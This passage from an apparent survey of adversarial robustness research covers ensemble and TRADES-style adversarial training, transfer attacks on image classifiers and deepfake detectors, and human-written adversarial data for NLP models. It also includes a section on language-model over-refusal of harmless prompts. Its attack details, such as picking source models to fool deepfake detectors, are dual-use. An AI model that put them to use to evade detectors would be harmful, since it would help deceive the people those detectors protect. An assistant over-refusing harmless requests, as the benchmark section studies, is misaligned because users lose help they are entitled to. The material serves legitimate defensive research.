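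More data does not reduce D. An opponent can make D large by designing an attack that differs from the usual ones, and the bound then guarantees very little. The bound is best read as covering attackers who do roughly what the developer expected.

### Results on ImageNet and in the 2017 competition

The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column is the worst result from 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training.

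| Network and training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks added | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks added | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
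| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks added | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on attacks made on other models cut the highest error on transferred attacks by about seven percentage points for both designs, but slightly raised error on unaltered images. Adding a third fixed network barely changed error on transferred attacks, and it made Inception v3 much more vulnerable to single-step attacks on itself, which now made up only a quarter of the attacks in training. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from decoupling the attacks from the model being trained, and only a little from using a variety of source models.

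Attackers who had full access to the network and used a better method were nearly as successful as before. Under two gradient steps, or a random step followed by one gradient step, the new networks had error rates similar to those of the network trained only on its own attacks (58.3% and 64.8% respectively for Inception v3). The method therefore protects mainly against attackers who have to work on a different model. Even these attackers might do better if they can query the target and see its scores, because they can make small changes to the input to estimate the gradient, then use the random-step attack. The team mentioned this possibility but didn't test it.

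Outsiders tested the networks in a NIPS 2017 competition. Entrants submitted either defences or attacks, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attacks could not query the defences. In the first development round, the team's Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack.

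The team then published the network, so that later attackers could compute gradients on it directly. Most of the leading defences in the final round were built on it. The winner, which added a method for removing adversarial noise, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against one of the attacks. Another entry altered each image at random before passing it to the published network, and it kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted. Some of these attacks targeted the published network with full access to it, but they did not target the random alterations. Average accuracy is a suitable measure for an operator who expects a mixture of attackers, but the worst case matters more against an opponent who can find out which attack works. Even the entry with the best worst-case accuracy misclassified nearly half of a set of easy images under its most damaging attack.

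### Combining classifiers at prediction time

Ensemble adversarial training produces a single network, and the fixed networks are not used after training. A prediction-time ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, usually by averaging their class probabilities. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient of the average and attack all the members at once, so the members need to have different weaknesses.

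*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) describes several ways to make an ensemble's members differ. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) adds a term to the training loss that rewards members for making different predictions, so each member becomes good at certain classes that others find difficult. But the members then overlap less, which Deng and Mu suspect works badly when there are many classes. DVERGE trains each member to resist the adversarial examples that exploit the other members' weaknesses, while still having several members learn each image. Other methods penalise members whose loss gradients point in similar directions.

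Developers had used such ensembles for some time without a general explanation of why they should beat a single network. Deng and Mu prove one result of this kind for ambiguous pairs, which are two examples that lie very close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each example, which makes such pairs harder to separate. Under the proof's assumptions, an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors on ambiguous pairs, on average, than a single network.

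The main assumption is that the networks are confident when right and less so when wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the threshold is 0.75. A network that classifies an example correctly gives the true class a probability of at least 0.75, and one that gets it wrong gives the other class at most 0.75. The true class then gets at least 0.25 from the mistaken network, so its average probability is at least 0.5 and the combined prediction is correct, apart from ties. The proof also requires each network to be right on one example of a pair and mildly wrong on the other at least 42.5% of the time.

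Averaging two networks can't help when both are wrong. Two networks that each fail on 40% of cases will both fail on 16% if their errors are independent, but on 40% if they fail on the same cases. The result also covers only pairs of simple fully connected networks, and its examples are close together by chance. An attacker who can see both networks will look for inputs on which both fail.

Such inputs are probably common, since accurate classifiers tend to share adversarial perturbations. A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* shows that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, the minimum probability that one perturbation fools both is only 2δ lower than the minimum for a single classifier. For two classifiers that disagree on 1% of inputs, the difference is two percentage points. If the theorem's assumptions about the data hold, this is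 a problem for diversity methods, because their members have to be accurate to be useful.

Deng and Mu compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using ensembles of eight small networks, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255. When the ensembles averaged their members' outputs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.53% for ADP and 39.20% for DVERGE. Accuracy was lower when the ensembles instead used the highest probability any member gave each class, because one confident but mistaken member can then determine the prediction. For GAL, a gradient-based method, it fell from 36.76% to 9.26%.

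Their own addition, iGAT, attacks the whole ensemble to find inputs that are hard for all the members, then divides these among the members for further training. Each attacked image usually goes to one of the members that already handle it best. Sending it to the weakest members instead gave the ADP ensemble 41.31% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.25% under iGAT's usual rule. Under AutoAttack, iGAT raised ADP to 40.36% and DVERGE to 39.48%, both well below the 57.14% that the single network from 2020 reached without extra images. That network is larger than any of the eight, so this isn't a fair test of ensembles, but diversity has clearly not replaced strong adversarial training.

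### When the attacker's model and data differ

Most tests of transferred attacks assume that the attacker has the same training data as the developer and often a similar network. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, varied both. They used three tasks with two classes each, such as telling cats from dogs, and collected separate sets of pictures from Bing and Google. For each task, they trained 240 target networks by combining the two data sources with three network designs, four balances between the classes and ten training methods, including ordinary training. They tested 13 attacks, seven computed on other networks and six simple changes such as blurring. The paper's breakdown comes to 129,600 evaluations, rounded up to over 130,000 in the abstract.

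The main measure is the relative fall in attack success after adversarial training. In 20.53% of assessments, this was negative, meaning the attack worked better against the adversarially trained network than against the ordinary one. The average deterioration in these cases was 35.89%.

In 72.53% of the failures, the attack was weak to begin with, succeeding less than a fifth of the time. Deterioration is measured in relative terms, so a rise in attack success from 2% to 3% counts as a deterioration of 50%, although it affects only one image in a hundred. Attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time accounted for 1.43% of the failures, and their average deterioration was only 2.72%.

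The paper also reports that failures are concentrated where the attacker's model and data don't match the target's. About 61% occurred when the network design and the class balance both differed, but the experiment's design puts half of all source and target pairs in that group, so the excess is modest. The contrast is clearer for pairs that matched in every respect, which made up about 4% of the total but only 1.6% of the failures.

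Of the nine adversarial methods, the closest to ensemble adversarial training is "Surrogate", which trains on attacks made on other network designs. (In the paper, "Ensemble" means training on two kinds of attack.) Surrogate training accounted for 8.11% of the failures, where an even split among the nine would be 11.1%, and training on single-step attacks alone accounted for 14.70%. The strongest attack overall was TI-FGSM, which other researchers designed in 2019 to transfer to defended models. The team computed attacks only on networks that had not undergone adversarial training, which may have made the defences look better than they are.

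In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the same approach to deepfake detectors, classifiers that separate real faces from those altered or generated by AI. They trained five detectors on the FaceForensics++ video collection and tested them on that collection and another, Celeb-DF. The table shows attack success averaged over three attacks. "Full mixture" means that the detector was trained on all three attacks, with the attacks computed on all five detector designs.

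| Attacker's model and test images | Ordinary training | Own PGD attacks | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, FaceForensics++ | 85.7% | 20.2% | 5.2% |
| Different design, FaceForensics++ | 68.7% | 34.2% | 6.2% |
| Same design, Celeb-DF | 53.0% | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Different design, Celeb-DF | 55.8% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

On familiar images, variety in training helped a lot. But the test attacks came from the same three methods and the same five designs as the training attacks, so the 6.2% doesn't measure how a detector would do against new ones. In a separate test, when the team trained detectors on two kinds of attack and tested them on the third, attacks from a different design succeeded about 39% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier test was harder in one respect, because they computed their attacks on networks not used in training.

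On Celeb-DF, the full mixture gave no protection. Some of the apparent attack success there must be ordinary error, because the detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF, and Serrano and colleagues count every misclassified attacked image as a success, even if the detector would have misclassified it without an attack. Adversarial training slightly improved the detectors' performance on unaltered Celeb-DF images, but their resistance to attacks seems to have been limited to the collection they were trained on.

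### Robust networks as a source of attacks

Adversarially trained networks can also help attackers. For *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and compared them with the ordinary versions. To test transfer, they computed attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

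| Network used to make the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training helped the target networks against attacks from ordinary networks, but made them far more vulnerable to attacks from other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. Maps of which pixels influenced a decision suggested that an adversarially trained network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. Different networks are likely to use the animal's shape, so an attack on that shape should transfer well. The maps cover only a few examples, so they support this explanation but don't establish it.

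The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 16, eight times the limit used in training, and adversarial training often gives little protection beyond its limit. The difference might be smaller for attacks within that limit.

Tramèr and colleagues had found the reverse, that attacks from adversarially trained networks transferred less well. The two results are probably compatible. Tramèr's networks were trained on single-step attacks and had masked gradients, which produce poor attacks against any target. Awad's team used a method that trains on each batch four times in a row and keeps improving the same perturbation, so it works more like a multi-step attack. If such training leaves the gradients intact and moves them towards features that many networks share, attacks based on those gradients will transfer well to other networks.

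This makes published robust networks a convenient tool for an attacker with no access to the target. Developers could include such networks among the fixed sources in ensemble adversarial training. They should at least include them in tests, because a defence tested only against attacks made on ordinary networks may look stronger than it is.

### Average sources and best sources

The choice of source model can change the result of a test completely. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors from six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on a different task) and five sets of fake images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images, trying to make it classify them as real, then tested the altered images on all the other detectors. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack,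 CW-EOT, which looks for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

Attack success averaged over all possible sources was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT, excluding images that the target already got wrong. A developer who tested a detector with one or two arbitrary sources could easily conclude that it was fairly safe.

Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as vulnerable if any source, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. With all the other detectors as possible sources, an average of 96.37% of images were vulnerable per target. The average was still 64.48% when they excluded every source that had the target's design or had trained on all the kinds of fake images the target had trained on.

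Under the stricter rule, a target trained on one kind of fake image has 30 eligible sources, and therefore 60 attacked versions of each picture. If each version had an independent 5% chance of success, about 95% of pictures would get through at least once. The actual figure is much lower, so some pictures seem to resist nearly every source while others are easy for many of them. The team describes these results as upper bounds because an attacker needs some way to find the version that works. Seeing the detector's final verdict on each attempt would be enough, and an attacker who can keep uploading versions of a picture until one stays online can see that verdict.

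Knowing how the target was made also helps an attacker choose a model on which to make the attacks. With other factors held equal, using a model with the target's network design added 22.34 percentage points to AutoAttack's success rate. For CW-EOT, shared pretraining added the most, at 21.25 points, followed by shared training data at 19.03. Many developers start from the same few public pretrained networks, so an attacker can often guess which one the target used, even if the developer keeps the other details secret.

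The 60 detectors had no adversarial training, and they were not very accurate to begin with when tested on all kinds of fakes together. A defended detector might show a smaller gap between the average source and the best one. But the winner of the 2017 competition, which was built to resist attacks, also did far worse against one attack than it did on average.

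## Training on samples near the decision boundary

Inputs far from a classifier's decision boundary have little influence on its position. In a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class, they have none. Suppose a spam filter uses one number per message, with good messages at 1, 2 and 4 and spam at 6 and 9. The boundary goes at 5, halfway between 4 and 6. Moving the spam at 9 to 20 doesn't affect the boundary, but moving the good message at 4 to 5 shifts it to 5.5. The messages at 4 and 6 are also the easiest to attack, since a change slightly larger than 1 flips either of them, while the message at 1 has to move by more than 4.

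Adversarial training should gain more from samples near the model's decision boundary than from other samples. The evidence from neural networks is mixed, partly because a sample can be near the boundary for different reasons. The network may not have learned it yet, the network may be too small to learn it, or people may disagree about its class.

### Stability training

Some small changes flip borderline inputs without any attacker. In one pair of neighbouring video frames that look identical, a network's score for "fox" was 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, reduced this instability by adding a penalty to the training loss:

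L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the original image x, and x′ is a copy with random noise added to every pixel. D measures how much the network's outputs on the two images differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't use the correct label.

The team kept the noisy copies out of L₀ because training on them as ordinary examples made the network worse at its main task. Doing so cut the score on an image-similarity ranking test from 7,312 to 5,065 at the heavier of two noise levels. The stability penalty raised the score slightly, from 7,312 to 7,368. On ImageNet photographs with very heavy JPEG compression, the penalty increased accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the originals stayed about the same.

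Stability training, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it, gives almost no protection against an attacker. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack. As with ordinary training on noisy images, the training included few of the changes that an attacker would choose.

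### Splitting robust error into two parts

Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty on differing outputs but replaced the noisy copy with the worst one that a search could find. Their reasoning starts from what robust error counts. An input adds to robust error if the model already gets it wrong, or if the model gets it right but some allowed change would flip the verdict. No input can be in both groups, so the shares add up:

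robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Suppose a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 inputs, and an attacker could make it misclassify another 250. Ordinary error is 8%, boundary error is 25%, and robust error is the sum, 33%. A developer can reduce boundary error by moving the boundary away from correctly classified inputs, but this may push other inputs onto the wrong side and increase ordinary error.

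Training can't minimise these counts directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every verdict as it was and so gives no gradient to follow. The team's method, TRADES, uses a smooth loss for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here x′ can be any point in the perturbation set around x. The first term compares the output on the original input with the correct label. The second compares the outputs on the original and attacked inputs, and 1/λ sets its weight. The min-max objective compares only the output on the attacked input with the label, so a developer cannot separately control accuracy on original inputs.

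The search for x′ starts with a tiny random change to x, because the outputs are identical at x itself and the gradient there is zero. PGD steps then increase the difference. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible ordinary error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. They extended the loss to more classes by analogy.

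The table applies the split to their CIFAR-10 results for one network design. Boundary error is accuracy on unaltered images minus accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, so a stronger attack would increase it.

| Weight on the second term (1/λ) | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

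Raising the weight from 1 to 5 reduces boundary error by 11 points and increases ordinary error by 5 points. This tradeoff is worthwhile if attacks are common, but not if nearly all inputs are benign. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but TRADES was about two points less accurate on unaltered images.

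*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a weakness in the second term when it explains a later method called MART. TRADES pulls the outputs on an image and its attacked copy together even when the network misclassifies the original. If the network confidently classifies both a cat and its attacked copy as a dog, the second term is small. MART compares the output on the attacked copy with the correct label, and gives more weight to the term for differing outputs when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

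### Weighting samples by distance to the boundary

TRADES gives every sample the same weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this wastes the network's limited capacity. Fitting the surroundings of every image takes so much capacity that even large networks failed to reach zero error on attacked training images within 100 passes through the data. As training goes on, more images are far enough from the boundary to resist the attack, and they can outweigh the few that still need work.

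In ordinary training, the loss itself gives borderline samples more influence, since it is larger for them. The team thinks this works less well in adversarial training, because a network trained on the highest-loss examples learns to keep all such losses down. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore sets the weights explicitly. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. One of their formulas for the weight is

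w = ½ · [1 + tanh(c + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

where K is the maximum number of steps and c is a constant. With K at 10 and c at 0, an image that flips after three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that flips after seven has a weight of 0.02, so the first counts about 55 times as much. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack have a κ of 0 and get the highest weight of all. In the main experiments, every image had equal weight for the first 30 passes, when the boundary was still too unsettled for the distance to mean much.

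At the end of training on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had 53.76% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one percentage point. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT did less well against some other attacks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) found an attack that removed the gain. It multiplies the network's raw class scores by 10 before computing the loss, which changes the gradient that PGD follows but not which class has the highest score.

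| Training method | 20-step PGD | Same attack with scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Scaling made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training and much stronger against GAIRAT. An attacker will use whichever version works better against each model, so a fair comparison does the same. On that comparison GAIRAT does worse, at 43.89% against 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training.

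A small calculation suggests why scaling the scores might help the attack. If the raw scores for three classes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the correct class first, the network's probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the gradient pushes towards both wrong classes almost equally. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the attack concentrates on the second class. Hitaj and colleagues describe the problem more generally as gradient masking caused by the uneven weights. Running PGD for 200 steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a developer who tested it only with longer attacks would have missed the fault.

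### Choosing which samples to attack

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several weighting methods in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* and found that they treat the hardest images in opposite ways. MART and GAIRAT strengthen robustness training on these images, while two other methods reduce it.

To see which was better, they gave each training image a running score, based on the probability the network assigned to its correct class under attack. They then changed how much weight TRADES put on robustness for the 30% of images with the lowest scores (the hard images) and the 30% with the highest (the easy ones). Increasing the weight for the easy images improved robustness but slightly reduced accuracy. Decreasing it for the hard images improved accuracy with little loss of robustness. Many of the hard images were difficult even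 for people to recognise.

The team's own method therefore gives easy images a larger robustness weight, or a larger attack step when training uses single-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, this prevented catastrophic overfitting in FastAT, a single-step method. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.1% to 89.2%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.9% to 37.3%. With GradAlign, another single-step method, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.2 points. The approach is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that weaker attacks on the most easily flipped training images barely affected robustness.

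Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, attacked only some of the training images and trained on the rest unaltered, to see whether the network would become robust on images it had never seen under attack. In one experiment, they attacked a single CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8% when that class was cats and 17.1% when it was cars. Without any adversarial training, it was close to zero.

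Robustness seems to transfer better from hard classes, and similarity between classes explains little of how well it transfers. Training on attacked cats gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks, while training on attacked cars gave 35%, even though cars look more like trucks. Cats are the hardest class in CIFAR-10, and cars are among the easiest.

The team also ranked individual images from easiest to hardest by how uncertain an ordinary network was about them. Other researchers have linked this uncertainty to closeness to the decision boundary. Attacking the hardest images first gave much better robust accuracy than attacking the easiest first. But attacking a random selection worked about as well as attacking the hardest, even when the selection was small. On all three data sets, attacking a random half of the images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training.

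Losch and colleagues conjecture that closeness to the boundary matters less than variety in the training images. If the easiest images are too much alike, that would explain why training on them works badly while training on a random selection works well. Random selection is also simpler for a developer who wants to save computing time, because ranking the images requires training another network first.

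These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, because Losch's team measured difficulty on a network without adversarial training, while Ge's team measured it under attack. An image that is hard for an ordinary network may still be learnable, but one that stays hard throughout adversarial training may not be.

### Samples that small networks cannot learn

Research on distillation supports this distinction. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce a robust teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. The record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, produced a student with 44.07%, while a 2021 teacher with 56.94%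 produced one with 52.21%.

The stronger teacher gave confident labels even on images that an attack had altered to fool the student. Its student overfitted, and robust accuracy fell by 5.44 points from its peak to the end of training, compared with 0.15 points for the weaker teacher's student. Only 20% of the student's adversarial examples also worked against the stronger teacher, while 98% worked against the weaker one. Lee and Chung's method gives more weight to training images whose adversarial versions also work against the teacher, and it improved the students' robust accuracy under AutoAttack on three data sets.

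Lee and Chung looked for the cause in their next paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). They trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods and ten random starts per method. All 60 networks of the smallest design, each at its most robust, got the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong. For the largest design, the number was 1,559.

Larger networks can learn many of these images, so most aren't simply mislabelled. But a small network may be unable to represent the features that make them recognisable under attack. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match it only by memorising irrelevant details. If the teacher is uncertain, the student has less need to do this. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network that they deliberately prevented from using one of the two useful features. Real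 networks are more complicated, but the experiments fit the theory.

Some samples are close to the boundary because the network can't learn them, so any method that puts the most weight on the closest samples would encourage the network to memorise them. Ge and colleagues found that GAIRAT, one such method, made robust overfitting worse, although its developers had reported that it helped. A developer could first train a few networks of the intended size and reduce the weight of images that all of them get wrong.

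### When a small change alters the true class

Other samples are hard because they are close to the boundary between the true classes. The methods described so far assume that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. If that is false, training a network to give the same answer throughout the perturbation set teaches it to ignore differences that change the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with an example that also shows the problem. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the true class alternates in strips of width ε. With ε at 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that follows this rule has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that labels every input positive is useless,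 but its robust error is only 50%. If the weight on the second term is large enough, TRADES has a lower loss for this classifier than for the accurate one.

When an input moves from 0.05 to 0.12, its true label changes from negative to positive, so a classifier that has learned the rule should change its prediction. Robust error counts this as a failure because it compares the new prediction with the old label.

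*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied the same problem in real classifiers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small alterations to handwritten digits that changed what people saw but stayed within the perturbation sets that robust models were built to withstand. The models kept giving the old answer even though the true class had changed, an error called excessive invariance. The usual adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity, where a model's answer changes although the true class doesn't. Defences against them made excessive invariance more common, so robust accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at telling classes apart.

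A smaller ε reduces the risk, but no single value suits every image because some images are much closer to another class than others are. Developers can also test for excessive invariance with contrast sets, which contain examples that people have edited slightly to change the correct label.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A language-model assistant should answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer process but refuse a similar one about killing a neighbour. It can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by complying with a harmful one. Training it to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal.

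Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, an early test for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts, many containing words that sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. With its original instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it is small and public, and developers have had years to train on similar prompts.

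*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with some 80,000 prompts that sound risky but should be safe to answer. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests, and the team also collected harmful prompts for comparison. The tested models that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones. This suggests that many models differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell the two kinds apart. Labels are a weak point in such a large collection, because people can disagree about whether a borderline prompt is harmless.

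Training data can make a model too compliant or too cautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of safe responses made a model much less likely to comply with harmful requests. When they added too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Suppose an assistant refuses any prompt whose estimated harm exceeds 0.5. It scores the question about the frozen process at 0.6 and a politely worded request for help with a poisoning at 0.55. Training only on harmless borderline prompts may raise the threshold to 0.65, so that the assistant answers both. If the training data also includes harmful prompts with similar wording, raising the threshold lowers the loss on the harmless prompts but raises it on the harmful ones, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the two.

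Jiang, Rao and colleagues used this approach in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), training on harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, and harmless prompts written in similar ways. They report that the full mixture gave a good balance between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with little loss of general ability. The harmless prompts alone can't produce this balance, and a fall in over-refusal is an improvement only if the model doesn't also comply more often with similarly worded harmful prompts.

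## Deceptive samples written by people and language models

A PGD step can raise a pixel value from 100 to 102, but a word like "cheap" can't be changed by a small numerical amount. An attacker can still use gradients to find the words that most affect a text classifier, but then has to replace them with whole words, which may change what the text means.

There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a change in wording. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I want to kill you" rewritten as "I would love to send you to heaven today". A hate-speech detector flagged the first sentence but not the second, which is still a threat even though most of the words are different. Changing only "kill" to "help" in the original would remove the threat. A perturbation set limited to one-word changes would therefore exclude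 the real attack and include an edit that changes the correct label.

Programs that generate adversarial text usually make only a few kinds of change, such as misspellings and synonym swaps. In one test that Chai and colleagues cite, lookalike letters and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. But training on lookalike letters gives a classifier little protection against a reworded threat. To cover more kinds of deception, developers pay some people to write deceptive text and others to check the labels.

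### Writing against a live model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected deceptive samples for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

Each writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw the probability the model gave each of the three labels. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer explained why the model might have failed. Otherwise the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people checked the label of each statement the model had misclassified, and a third settled disagreements. The team then trained a new model on the collected data and began another round against it.

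In one case, the passage described the assassination of a newspaper editor, and the writer stated that another person had "laid waste to" him. The statement was correct, but the model chose "neither". The writer guessed that the model had not recognised the idiom.

These writers were adaptive attackers with access to the model's scores. From the second round on, the program picked a model at random from a group for each attempt, so that the writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model.

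| Round | Statements for training | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the model's error | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The third round added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9%. In the last two rounds, checkers failed to confirm about half of the apparent successes, so a developer who skipped the checking would have trained on many doubtful labels.

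The next table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa models on test statements from each round. Each test set contains only confirmed errors by that round's models. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data sets | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Older data and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Older data and rounds 1–2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
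| Older data and all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on one round's statements improved results on that round and earlier ones, but not on the next. The 20.4% is low partly because the writers had targeted models trained on exactly that data. However, the models with less training did about as badly on the same statements, so the writers had mostly found weaknesses that existed before the extra training.

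Accuracy on two ordinary data sets changed by less than half a point. The team also reserved some writers' statements for the tests. The fully trained model scored 49.7% on these statements and 53.7% on the combined test, which suggests that it had learned some habits of the writers in its training data.

### Adversarial questions compared with ordinary ones

Writers would have produced useful training data even without a model to fool. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether trying to fool a model makes the data more useful. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they saw. The pay was 75 cents per passage, plus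 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five questions doubled the pay for that passage.

The team collected more than 150,000 questions for about $50,000. From these they built training sets that matched in size and in the number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and another was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written. The table gives the share of questions that a RoBERTa model answered exactly right after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

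| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first two test sets, both of which people had written to defeat a model. Ordinary questions worked better on most of the others. For BERT itself, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside test sets. Mixing the new questions with 23,100 older ones narrowed the gap but didn't reliably reverse it.

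Workers had an incentive to find a weakness quickly and keep using it. Those trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions beginning with "when" or "who", which BERT was probably good at, and more that needed numerical reasoning. In random samples of 100 questions, 18 of theirs were numerical, compared with seven of the ordinary ones. That may be why the adversarial data helped on DROP, where many questions require arithmetic.

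Keeping only the successful questions made the data even narrower. The random selection did better than the successful questions on four of the five tests in the table and almost as well on the fifth, so developers have good reason to keep the failed attempts too. Nie and colleagues kept them in their training sets.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the advantage of adversarial data takes many rounds to appear. They reduced the inference task to ten paragraphs and two labels so they could finish a round in about a day and run 20 rounds. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

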